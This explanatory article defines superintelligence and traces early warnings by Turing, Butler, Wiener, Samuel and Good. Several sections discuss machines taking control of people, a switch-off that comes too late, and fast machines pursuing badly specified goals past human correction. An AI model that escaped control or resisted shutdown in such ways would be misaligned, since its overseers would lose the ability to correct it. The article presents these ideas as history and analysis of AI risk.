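# Superintelligence: what the term means, and why a few early thinkers took the prospect seriously

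## What superintelligence means

Superintelligence is intelligence far above the human level across nearly all kinds of intellectual work. In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), the word usually refers to a hypothetical machine, or a large system of machines working together, that would outdo people at scientific research, engineering, planning, persuasion and most other mental work. A program that nobody can beat at a single game does not qualify, because its ability is too narrow. Artificial superintelligence is usually abbreviated as ASI.

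The idea of superintelligence is nearly as old as the electronic computer. Mathematicians raised it in the 1950s, a statistician defined it in 1965, and a few philosophers and computer scientists argued over it from the 1990s on, while most of the AI field paid little attention. *From AGI to ASI*, by the Google DeepMind researchers Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), says that human-level AI has gone within about ten years from far-fetched speculation to a goal that many of the largest AI organisations hope to reach in the next decade. The paper examines what might come after that.

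The word "superintelligence" has never had a fixed meaning, so a forecast that superintelligence will arrive by a certain year, or never, can be right under one definition and wrong under another.

### Four definitions

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued that such machines could design better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion", a rapid rise in machine intelligence.

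In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills and wisdom among those fields, as well as creativity in science. His definition leaves open whether the intellect is conscious and what it runs on, which could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. It excludes companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and they do much worse than a single brain at many tasks (the scientific community can't hold a real-time conversation, for example).

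In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined the term more loosely, as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. He dropped the comparison with the "best human brains" and didn't specify another level of human skill. Genewein and colleagues set a stricter standard, requiring an ASI to exceed what large groups of human experts can do on virtually all tasks.

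| Definition | Whom the system must outdo | Over what range |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Any single person, however clever | All intellectual activities |
| Bostrom, 1998 | The best human brains | Practically every field |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Humans, at no stated level of skill | Virtually all domains of interest |
| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | Large, well-coordinated groups of experts | Virtually all tasks and domains of human activity |

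Good's standard and Bostrom's of 1998 are close, since a machine that surpasses any person, however clever, also surpasses the best. They differ in the range of abilities they require. Taken literally, Good's "all" allows no exceptions, so a machine that outdid everyone at everything except judging poetry would fail his test but pass Bostrom's. The larger difference is between surpassing individuals and surpassing organised groups. Most of what people point to as human intellectual achievement, such as a vaccine, a space programme or a branch of mathematics, came from many people over many years, and a machine could be cleverer than each of them without matching what they did together.

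Genewein and colleagues define ASI by comparison with a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, roughly the size of a whole specialised research field or a large corporation, who work for ten years on a single problem. An ASI must reliably outperform such a group and must also be faster, "say by a factor of 10 or more". The group is limited to the technology and learning available in 2010 because people can do more with better tools and textbooks, so the human standard would otherwise keep rising. In the extreme case, people could meet any challenge by first building a superintelligence and then letting it do the task, and no machine could ever count as superhuman.

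Under this definition, a machine would have to do better in about one year than 20,000 experts could in ten years, or 200,000 person-years of work. It would have to do this on nearly any problem, whether in law, materials science, military planning or mathematics. Adding people doesn't help with some tasks, so the definition uses the best result that people could achieve with a group of the ideal size, which may be a single person. One ASI may also consist of millions of copies of a program running in parallel.

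The paper considers a still higher bar, under which a system is an ASI when adding a large group of humans to it no longer improves its results. It sets this aside, partly because the bar might be much higher than the previous one and partly because it could wrongly suggest that humans would have no role left. Even if people could add no cognitive work, someone would still have to direct the system toward results people find worthwhile.

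No one can run the 2010 comparison, so the definition is more useful for imagining superintelligence than for testing whether a system has reached it. It does show how far apart the different thresholds are. A system that only equalled human experts in every field would already have a breadth that no person has. Genewein and colleagues accept that such a system would arguably be a form of superintelligence, but their own definition requires more.

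### Narrow AI, AGI and the uneven systems of 2026

A narrow AI is strong in one domain. The best chess programs beat every human player but can do nothing else. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is superhuman at predicting the shape a protein folds into, a task of great scientific value, but it is still narrow. Genewein and colleagues explicitly say that neither AlphaFold nor the Go-playing program AlphaGo is an ASI. Fletcher and Khan point out in *Pathways to AGI* (2026) that search engines have recalled more facts than any single human for at least a decade, and that nobody has described one as a general intelligence.

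Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks, but there is little agreement on a more precise definition. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Google DeepMind defined it in 2025 as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Fletcher and Khan, who collect these definitions, object that humans differ enormously, so the comparison could be with the best person at each task, an average person or someone picked at random. They also regard the companies' definitions as political instruments, since each one directs attention to what the company sells. One leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI even tied AGI to $100 billion in profits.

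Academic definitions tend to put more weight on learning. The AI researcher François Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, because a developer can make a system perform well on a known task by preparing enough data for it. Pei Wang, another researcher, defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. On either view, a long list of impressive results is weaker evidence of general intelligence than it looks.

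Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. This is a modest standard, since the median person cannot prove theorems or design a bridge. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because existing systems already are.

The AI models of 2026 fit badly into these categories. They are far too broad to be narrow AI. They have proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. They have also translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. Daniela Amodei, the president of the AI company Anthropic, has compared its model Claude at coding with the company's top engineers. But Genewein and colleagues,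 who list most of these feats, also find clear practical limitations in continual learning (taking in new knowledge while in use), tasks with very long inputs, and robust planning. Researchers call this profile "jagged" because it is far above human level on some tasks and below it on others that people find ordinary. Whether such a model counts as AGI depends on which tasks are included. It is not a superintelligence under any of the four definitions, because they all require superiority in nearly every area.

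### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

In his 2014 book, Bostrom described three ways a mind could exceed ours. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter on these forms of superintelligence, summarises them.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. At a thousand times human speed, it would get through a year of thought in under nine hours, and the outside world would seem to it to be almost standing still. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. It does best on problems that can be divided into parts, and it improves when members are added or better organised. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do, however long they have. Similarly, a chimpanzee with a thousand years to think would still not arrive at algebra.

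Bostrom argued that these forms differ in "direct reach", the tasks each is good at, but have the same "indirect reach", because any of them could eventually create the others. A fast enough mind, for example, could do the research needed to build a better one.

Making a worker faster has a different effect from adding more workers. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. One person working at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel find it only a little sooner than one. Large organisations also spend a lot of effort on communication between their parts. In the discussion below the guide, one commenter argued that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and blamed the way science is organised. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the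 easy discoveries. The commenter's figures come from counts of notable advances and cannot show which explanation is right. On either account, millions of copies of an expert-level AI would not automatically do a million experts' worth of useful work.

The 2014 scheme also modifies Bostrom's earlier exclusion of groups. Today's companies still don't qualify, because they are slow and poor at too many things, but a group of minds could qualify if it were connected tightly enough and capable enough in all areas. The millions of parallel copies that DeepMind describes are a collective of this kind.

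### Advantages that grow with computing power, and limits that remain

Much of the case for expecting machines to pass the human level, rather than settle near it, rests on differences between computers and brains. According to the reading-group guide, Bostrom wrote in 2014 that electronic components run about ten million times faster than neurons and can exchange signals about two million times faster. A brain also has to fit inside a skull, while a data centre has no comparable limit on its size.

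Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital intelligence, all of which grow as computing becomes faster or more plentiful:

- **Input and output speed.** Current language models take in several books in seconds.
- **Internal processing speed.** More computing power can shorten each chain of reasoning or allow many chains to run side by side.
- **Working memory and memorisation.** Today's systems already memorise large parts of the internet.
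- **Independence from any one machine.** A program can move to newer or more efficient hardware, perhaps while it is running, or spread over several machines.
- **Lossless copying.** Operators can duplicate a system together with everything it has learned, pause the copies and restart them.
- **Sharing of experience.** Copies can pass on recordings of what they have seen and done. Identical copies can even exchange the adjustments that learning makes to their internal settings.

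The ability to be copied is probably the biggest difference between a machine intelligence and a human one. Raising and training a surgeon takes decades, and each additional surgeon takes just as long. Once an expert exists as software, a second one requires only another computer to run it. Humans also benefit from faster computers, but only by using them, while the software itself runs faster, so the gap widens as hardware improves.

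Brains may have some advantages over machines too. They may use less energy, since analogue computation can in principle be more efficient than digital. Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher whose argument the DeepMind paper discusses, suspects that people had to build deep, compact models of the world because they communicate so slowly, and that machines, which can communicate much faster, may never need to. Training on human writing seems to pass some of those models on to machines, but it is unclear whether it passes on enough.

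A superintelligence would not be all-powerful. Physics limits how fast signals travel and how much information fits into a given space, and it sets a minimum on the energy needed to erase information. Many processes also take time, however intelligent the person or machine running them. A drug trial that needs five years of follow-up, for example, still takes five years unless a simulation is accurate enough to replace it. Building things takes time, energy and materials. Measurements have finite precision, which restricts what anyone can predict or control. Some mathematical problems seem to need impractical amounts of computation, and the results of Gödel and Turing show that no general procedure can answer certain kinds of questions.

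It is hard to know what these limits rule out in practice, because bounds on computation usually concern the worst case and approximate solutions often do far better. Genewein and colleagues admit that they cannot tell from their list whether an ASI could cure ageing or restore the pre-industrial climate. But the list does rule out the inference, which both enthusiasts and critics sometimes make, that a system far more intelligent than us could do anything.

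### The Legg–Hutter measure

All four definitions rest on an undefined notion of intelligence. The best-known attempt to make that notion exact comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are also among the authors of *From AGI to ASI*. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, began with a sentence in ordinary language: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned it into a formula:

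Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

In the formula, π is the agent, which can be anything that receives information and chooses actions. Formally, it is a rule that takes the whole history so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. The environment, μ, can be a game, a puzzle or a job, and it responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The reward signal defines what counts as success in that environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there. Σ means a sum over all computable environments, which are those a computer program could in principle simulate. The result, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

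The remaining term, 2^(−K(μ)), is a weight. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each additional bit halves the weight, so an environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and one whose shortest program is 20 bits long has a weight of about a millionth. Legg and Hutter explain in *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) that unequal weights are necessary because there are infinitely many environments, with no limit on their complexity, and an equally weighted average of them does not exist. Giving simpler environments more weight follows Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses.

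A small game from *Universal Intelligence* shows why the sum rewards generality. Someone tosses two coins repeatedly, and before each toss the player guesses whether there will be 0, 1 or 2 heads. A right guess earns a dollar. With fair coins, the best policy is to say 1 every time, which wins half the rounds. If each coin instead comes up heads nine times in ten, saying 1 wins only 18% of rounds, while saying 2 wins 81%. A player who watches the results and adapts does about as well with fair coins as one who always says 1, but earns much more over many versions of the game. The formula extends this comparison to every game that a computer could run.

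Legg and Hutter also had to decide how to weigh early rewards against later ones. One agent may earn 0.9 points per round from the start, while another explores for 80 rounds at 0.2 points and then earns 1.0 per round. The first agent leads by 90 points to 36 after 100 rounds, but the explorer leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000. A common approach is to discount future rewards at a fixed rate, but any fixed rate gives almost no weight to rewards beyond some horizon, and for every horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. The measure therefore uses undiscounted total reward and includes only environments in which that total has an upper bound.

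No one can calculate the score. Finding K(μ) requires checking every shorter program to be certain that none produces the same environment. Some of these programs never finish, and Turing's halting problem shows that no general method can tell which ones will eventually stop. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) lists this incomputability as one of the definition's two major limitations. Even if the weights were known, the sum would run over infinitely many environments. Researchers can replace K with a computable substitute and test an agent on a sample of environments, as Legg and Hutter suggested. But *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the original measure as only a theoretical definition, unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

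The measure is still useful as a picture because it has a known maximum, a mathematical agent called AIXI that Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI treats every computable environment as a possible account of the world, revises the probabilities as evidence comes in and plans accordingly. Other agents can do better in some environments, but none has a higher weighted average across all of them. AIXI is also incomputable, and real systems can only approach it. Genewein and colleagues therefore describe a continuum with AGI somewhere along it, ASI well above AGI and AIXI at the upper end. The theory puts no barrier near the human level, though it doesn't show how to build a system that passes that level. Genewein and colleagues also concede that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong way to measure usefulness in this one.

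### The objection that intelligence is not one quantity

Measuring intelligence with a single number, as this formula does, is open to an old objection. The psychologist Anne Anastasi, whom Legg and Hutter quote, held that intelligence is a composite of several functions rather than a single ability. Fletcher and Khan raise the same objection about AI. They call a one-dimensional measure a poor proxy for the many kinds of human competence, and cite the troubled history of IQ testing and the psychologist Howard Gardner's theory of at least eight distinct intelligences, including musical, spatial and interpersonal. If they are right, there might be no scale on which to judge whether something is "more intelligent than humans."

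Legg and Hutter reply that they measure how well an agent achieves its goals and leave open which capacities make it succeed. Reasoning, memory, planning and abstraction may be quite separate capacities, and an agent could combine some of them with others that humans lack.

Judging whether a machine is superintelligent needs no formula, because the definitions require better performance across tasks, and tasks can be compared one at a time. If a machine does better than people at chemistry, negotiation, writing and every other task on a long list, it comes out ahead however the tasks are weighted, so nobody has to decide how much chemistry is worth a given amount of negotiation. Similarly, someone who beat the world record in every athletics event would be the best athlete, even though athletics has no agreed unit of fitness.

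The answer covers only the case of near-total superiority. When a system is better than humans at some tasks and worse at others, as the models of 2026 are, its ranking depends on how the tasks are weighted, and there may be no single answer to how close it is to human level. Arguments that assume all abilities rise smoothly together as intelligence increases need separate support. The answer also doesn't resolve Fletcher and Khan's worry about which tasks belong on the list. Benchmarks mostly contain well-specified problems, while much of human competence lies in dealing with conflicting goals and missing information. If the list contained only exam questions, we could wrongly classify a system as superintelligent.

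All these definitions concern ability. They leave open what a superintelligence would try to do, and so whether it would be dangerous.

### The word in American politics

In 2026 the term acquired a second meaning in the United States. On 29 September President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that the order defines the new term as whatever existing law calls artificial intelligence: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. A film-recommendation service fits that description, so the term in this sense does not imply greater ability. The law firm Wiley,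 in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), concluded that the order changes terminology but not the scope of federal law. A new legal definition may follow, since Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft one.

Some companies had their own reasons to adopt the term. Lawler (2026), in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, links the change in wording to worry in Washington and Silicon Valley about a public backlash against AI and data centres. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, began calling data centres "super intelligence factories", and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had long used the word as a brand. But in a YouGov poll that week, 53% of respondents thought "artificial intelligence" was the better term, while 9% preferred "super intelligence".

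The double meaning causes practical trouble because some politicians want to ban superintelligence in the older sense. Six days before the order, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described a plan by two members of Congress to ban superintelligence as one particular type of AI. Under the order's definition, the same ban would cover spam filters. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has told state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu expects Congress to do the same, and to reserve the new term for frontier models that are close to superintelligence or have reached it.

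## Turing and Wiener, 1951–1960: the first warnings

Two mathematicians who helped create computing were among the first to warn about where it might lead. Alan Turing, who had described the general-purpose computer on paper in 1936, argued in 1951 that thinking machines would probably overtake people and eventually take control. Norbert Wiener of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), raised a different concern in print in 1960. He thought a machine could do us great harm without being smarter than us if it worked fast toward a purpose we had stated badly.

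### Turing's "heretical theory"

Turing (1951) gave the lecture *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio programme in which a panel discussed a guest's talk. He began with the common belief that you cannot make a machine think for you. He suggested that people believed this because the machines they knew repeated one job without variety. Logicians knew that other kinds were possible, such as a machine that could search for a proof or disproof of a given formula. If neither existed, the machine would run forever without an answer, but Turing compared this to mathematicians, who had worked on Fermat's last theorem for hundreds of years without settling it.

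A harder objection came from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. It applies to any list of axioms that is consistent (never leads to a contradiction), is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and has proofs that a machine could check. For any such list, Gödel showed how to construct a statement about numbers, G, that is true exactly when G has no proof from those axioms. Because the axioms are consistent, no such proof exists, so G is true. A machine that outputs only what it can prove from the axioms will never output G, but a mathematician reasoning outside the axioms can see that G is true. The same construction works for every machine of this kind, so it seems that none can match a mathematician.

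Turing accepted Gödel's theorem but rejected the conclusion drawn from it, because the argument applies only to machines that never make mistakes. Mathematicians do make mistakes, and Turing thought this was unavoidable if they were sometimes to hit on an entirely new method. If a machine is also allowed to guess and be wrong, the theorem does not limit which truths it can find along with its errors.

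The objection has another weakness, which became important after the philosopher J. R. Lucas revived the objection in 1961. The mathematician knows that G is true only if he knows that the axioms are consistent. He may be confident that a short, familiar list of axioms is consistent. But if the axioms captured everything his brain would ever accept as proved, he would have no obvious way to check their consistency. He could then fail on his own version of G just as the machine does, and nobody has shown that people escape this limit.

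Turing claimed that a machine could behave much like a human mind, including making mistakes. A machine built to pass a fixed range of tests wouldn't prove this, because repeating the same mistakes would reveal that it was a machine. The machine had to learn from experience, so he proposed starting with a fairly simple one and educating it.

Turing's machine would play chess, Go and perhaps bridge, and converse by typewriter. It would keep an indexed record of everything it had done and been told. Faced with a choice, it would look up what it had done in similar situations and how well that had turned out. A schoolmaster would mark results as good or bad with two keys, "pleasure" and "pain". The machine would later learn by association to treat other things as good or bad, such as signs that the schoolmaster was angry. To prevent cheating, Turing would not let the schoolmaster know how the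 machine worked, or let the mechanic who built it do any teaching. He also wanted to add random digits, so that experience alone would not determine the machine's behaviour. Developers still train AI systems by rewarding good results, though the machines work very differently.

Turing then assumed that thinking machines could be built and asked what would follow. He expected intellectuals to resist for fear of losing their jobs, although he thought they would have plenty to do trying to understand the machines. Once machine thinking had started, he said, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Machines would not die, and they could talk to one another to sharpen their wits. He therefore expected them to take control at some stage, as Samuel Butler had described in *Erewhon*.

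### What Butler had imagined

Butler's satirical novel of 1872 describes a country that has banned most machinery. Its people once had advanced machines, but a scholar persuaded them that machines would eventually supplant humanity, and they destroyed everything invented in the previous 271 years. The novel gives his case in *The Book of the Machines*, which asks the reader to imagine someone looking at the early Earth when it was a hot ball with a cooling crust. That observer would have thought it impossible for anything conscious to come from it, and would have been wrong. The scholar argues that the dullness of existing machines is therefore poor evidence about later ones. He fears how quickly machines are changing.

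In this account, machines take control without a revolt. People already spend their lives feeding and repairing machines and helping them multiply, and could not survive without them. Each improvement benefits the machine's owner, so dependence grows by small steps until the machines become the masters. In an earlier version, published in 1863, Butler expected the machines to treat us kindly, much as we treat horses and dogs, because they would still need us for maintenance.

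Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, reads Butler's machines as a satire of Darwin's theory of evolution, so it is hard to say how much of the forecast Butler meant seriously. Butler's novel was a favourite of the young Turing, and his mother thought it might have set him thinking about building an intelligent machine.

### The BBC talk

The BBC broadcast Turing's *Can Digital Computers Think?* on 15 May 1951, as part of a series on calculating machines. The talk argued more directly that thought is computable. With enough storage and time, a digital computer can imitate any other machine whose behaviour someone could in principle calculate. If the brain is such a machine, then a suitably programmed computer can behave like a brain. Turing admitted that this premise about the brain was open to challenge. Nobody knew how to do the calculation, and the physicist Arthur Eddington had argued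 that quantum indeterminacy made it impossible even in theory. Turing also thought that the computers of 1951 probably had too little storage.

Turing said that if a machine could think, it might think better than we do. Even if we could keep it subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", we would feel greatly humbled as a species. He compared the prospect with being overtaken by pigs or rats, which nobody worries about because we have lived with them for a long time without their becoming much cleverer. He thought the danger from machines was closer. If it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next millennium, so he called it "remote but not astronomically remote".

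Turing was bolder about conversation. He thought that by the end of the century people would probably find it extremely difficult to tell a machine's typed answers from a person's. Machines that could answer that fluently on almost any subject arrived in the 2020s, about two decades later than he expected.

### Is computable thought enough?

Turing's conclusion depends on several premises besides the claim that thinking can be computed. That claim implies that some program could think as well as a person, but not that anyone can find the program or that a computer can run it in a useful time. A machine that took a thousand years to do an hour's thinking would satisfy the claim. Turing proposed finding the program by educating a machine, but in 1951 his proposal was only a sketch.

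Turing's two reasons give some support to the next step, from human level to something higher. A machine that never died could go on learning long after a human expert had retired. But it might also learn less with each decade, as human experts often do, and people already sharpen their wits on one another and inherit the work of the dead through books. Turing's reasons therefore better support the prospect of a machine that surpasses any individual than one that surpasses the whole scientific community.

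Turing could have made a stronger case in the lecture by pointing out that operators can copy a program and run it on faster hardware.

Turing asserted in the lecture that machines would overtake humans quickly, but he did not explain why this would take years rather than centuries. I. J. Good, who had worked with him during the war, later supplied a mechanism.

Turing's expectation that machines would take control also needs support, since the cleverest people rarely govern everyone else. The pleasure and pain keys would give a machine something to seek, but Turing never asked what it might do to get it. Butler's idea that people gradually come to depend on machines supplies part of the missing argument, because it doesn't require machines to be ambitious. It does require people to keep handing over work even when they can see where this leads. Turing didn't propose a way to prevent machines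 from taking control. He mentioned cutting the power in passing, but was more interested in the blow to human pride.

### How people took Turing

Much of the recorded reaction came before the 1951 talks, in response to earlier statements of the same views. In June 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson gave a lecture against thinking machines, and *The Times* reported his argument that no machine would write a sonnet out of emotions it had felt. Turing told the paper that he saw no reason why a machine should not eventually compete with the human intellect in any field. He added that a machine would appreciate a sonnet written by another machine better than a person would.

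Gonçalves describes how Turing's contemporaries responded. A Benedictine monk, Illtyd Trethowan, urged "responsible scientists" to dissociate themselves from Turing's programme. The *British Medical Journal* wrote that Turing probably had not meant his remark about sonnets to be taken too seriously. Turing's colleague Max Newman tried to calm the dispute by narrowing the question to whether machines could imitate anything that deserved to be called thought. In 1952 the philosopher Wolfe Mays wrote of the "Frankenstein nature of the machine-mind". These critics disputed whether machines could think, or disliked the idea that they might, but none of them answered Turing's argument about what would happen if they could.

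Turing tried to explain the resistance in a 1948 report, where he called the unwillingness to admit a rival in intellectual power "purely emotional" and said that intellectuals had the most to lose. In his 1950 paper, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, he named this the "heads in the sand" objection. He may have been right about the motive, but people who dislike a conclusion can still have good reasons to doubt it.

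Later scholars also had trouble deciding how serious Turing was. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, wrote in 2004 that the passages about machines taking control were "no doubt" comic-strip stuff. Gonçalves argues that the irony had a serious point and was aimed at intellectuals who used their position to protect their power. His best evidence is that Turing returned to the theme every year from 1947 to 1951, though the reasons Turing gave have the same force whether or not he was joking.

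### Wiener's argument from speed

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, disputed the belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. His main evidence was the checkers (draughts) programs of the time. A simple program scores each possible move, giving fixed weights to factors such as captured pieces and mobility, and plays the move with the highest score. A learning program also reviews past games and changes the weights to fit the games it won. After 10 to 20 hours of playing and training, such a program could beat the person who had written it. Its tactics and the weights it arrived at were often unforeseen.

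Wiener worried that a machine could finish a task before anyone understood what it was doing. Perhaps we can eventually understand anything a machine does, but this is little help if we understand it too late, as when a driver reacts after the car has hit the wall. Wiener did not conclude that the machine was more intelligent, and he expected the brain to remain better at some level for a long time.

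An off switch does not solve this problem, because people also need to know when something is going wrong. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls because he cannot feel the position of his own body. Turing's suggestion of turning off the power "at strategic moments" would work only if we recognised those moments, so it could fail even if the machine did nothing to resist.

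Speed is most dangerous when the machine has the wrong purpose, a problem Wiener illustrated with stories about magic that grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man receives a talisman that grants three wishes and asks for £200. Soon afterwards an official from his son's factory tells him that the machinery has killed his son and that the company is sending £200 as consolation. The wish gave the man exactly what he asked for, but it did not protect his son's life because he had not thought to include that. Next he wishes, again incompletely, for his son's return, and a ghost knocks at the door. He uses the last wish to send it away.

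In Wiener's example, an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity, and a mountain of unsaleable bottles bankrupts him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The damage depends on how fast the machine works compared with how often someone checks it. Suppose the factory makes 100,000 more bottles a day than anyone will buy, and the owner sees his accounts every 90 days. By the first report, he has nine million surplus bottles. If the daily surplus were ten times as large, the same instructions would leave him with ninety million.

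Wiener feared the same mistake in nuclear war. Nobody could train a machine on real nuclear wars, so designers would have to use a war game. If the rules for winning differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win by those rules and sacrifice national survival. Wiener concluded that when we cannot interfere effectively with a fast machine, we need to be certain that the goal we give it is "the purpose which we really desire". Nick Bostrom and others later applied this problem to superintelligence.

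Wiener also doubted that a machine could be both highly intelligent and fully obedient. Slaveholders had wanted both qualities in their slaves, he wrote, but clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their Roman masters. This analogy is weaker than the argument from speed, because a slave has interests of his own and Wiener did not explain why a machine would have any. He offered only a general remedy, that our understanding of machines should advance in step with their performance.

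### Samuel's reply

The press took notice. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a newspaper clipping headed "Machines That Think Held Evil". Arthur Samuel, an IBM researcher who had written a famous checkers program that learned, replied in *Science* in September 1960. In a passage collected in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie". He argued that it has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" derived from these by the programmer's rules.

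Much of this misses Wiener's point. The bottle factory has no will either, and it ruins its owner by carrying out the intention he gave it. Samuel's better argument was that people must understand how to do something before they can instruct a machine to do it. If that were true, our understanding would always stay ahead of the machines.

In *Will the computer outwit man?*, a *Fortune* feature, Burck (1964) reported Samuel's reasons. Samuel said his program beat him through memory, accuracy and speed, and used no technique that a person could not know. He expected programs to modify their own rules and even design more powerful machines, but only after people had shown them how. He acknowledged that a machine as complex as the brain might be an exception and act independently of us. But he said too little was known about the brain's wiring to build a reasonable copy, and he put the chance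 of success at about that of every American having a heart attack on the same night.

Burck supported this by citing other people's estimate that duplicating the brain's cells and connections would cost more than $1 quintillion, at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. But the article's own figures of 10 billion cells and an average of 100 connections each give a cost of about $10.5 billion at those prices. The cost would reach $1 quintillion only if every cell connected to every other.

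Samuel's exception turned out to matter more than his rule. Today's leading AI models are artificial neural networks, and although these are not copies of a brain, their developers cannot fully explain how they reach their answers. Training adjusts the strengths of a network's connections, so nobody has to write down the method it ends up using.

In 1964 the warnings came from people other than the researchers with the highest hopes for machines. Burck quotes Marvin Minsky of MIT as predicting that computers would in many ways be smarter than people within thirty years, and reports no alarm from him. Herbert Simon still stood by his 1957 forecast that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, though no computer beat a reigning world champion in a match until 1997. The warnings in Burck's article come from David Johnson and Arthur Kobler, who feared that military computers would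 react too fast for the people nominally in charge. Burck thought that their case rested on "supposition and extrapolation", and that competitors would punish any company that left its judgement to a machine. But competition can also favour a company that stops waiting for people to check the machine's decisions.

Wiener kept to his view in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report. He said there was definitely a danger of computers getting the upper hand, and blamed "intellectual laziness" about what machines can and cannot do.

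In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later warnings an "almost paranoid obsession" and judged the fears "largely unjustified". He preferred a 1952 paper in which Wiener had seen no great harm in computers. Wiener's views had changed less sharply than Samuel implied. Pessimists Archive, a newsletter, describes a 1949 draft article in which Wiener already used the genie stories and warned that machines would do what we ask rather than what we ought to ask. Samuel could fairly point out that computers had done far more good than harm by 1981. But he also noted that Wiener's calm in 1952 had rested partly on the mistaken belief that computers would always be severely limited.

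## I. J. Good, 1965: the argument for an intelligence explosion

The British statistician Irving John Good gave a reason to expect machines to overtake people quickly, which Turing's lecture had not done. His intelligence explosion depends on what researchers now call recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and the improved AI is then better at improving AI still further.

The argument takes up one paragraph near the beginning of Good's 1965 paper. The rest is chiefly about how a brain or a machine might store and recall meanings.

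### From Bletchley Park to the perceptron

In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the filmmaker James Barrat traces how Good came to the idea. Hugh Alexander, Britain's chess champion, recruited Good to the code-breaking centre at Bletchley Park, where he became Turing's chief statistician. Their machines searched for German cipher settings by ruling out improbable ones. Off duty, Good and Turing played chess and talked about machines that might play it, and about intelligent machines in general.

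Good's interest in the brain came from the psychologist Donald Hebb. In a 1949 book, Hebb proposed that the connection between two brain cells grows stronger when both are active together, so that a group of cells gradually starts to work as a unit. Frank Rosenblatt used a similar principle in the perceptron of 1957, a network of artificial neurons that learned to recognise simple visual patterns. IBM asked Good to evaluate the perceptron, and he concluded that such networks were as likely as ordinary programming to lead to an intelligent machine. If a network could learn what words mean through reward and correction, as a child does, researchers would not first have to solve every problem in the theory of meaning.

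Good (1959) had already made the argument in his report for IBM, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*. He wrote that a good enough machine "can be put to work designing an even better machine", and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. It might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on what the machines did, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. The idea may be older than his work on the perceptron, since Good also cites a book review he published in 1951, the year of Turing's lecture.

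### The argument step by step

Written out as premises and conclusions, the paragraph of 1965 runs roughly as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. Those machines could do the same in their turn.
5. There would then be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would be left far behind.
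6. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good did not write down step 4, but the explosion depends on it. Step 3 is also less secure than it looks, because the first two premises show only that the machine would design better machines than people can. Designing a machine better than itself might be much harder. Good must also assume that the ability to improve machines grows at least as fast as the difficulty of improving them.

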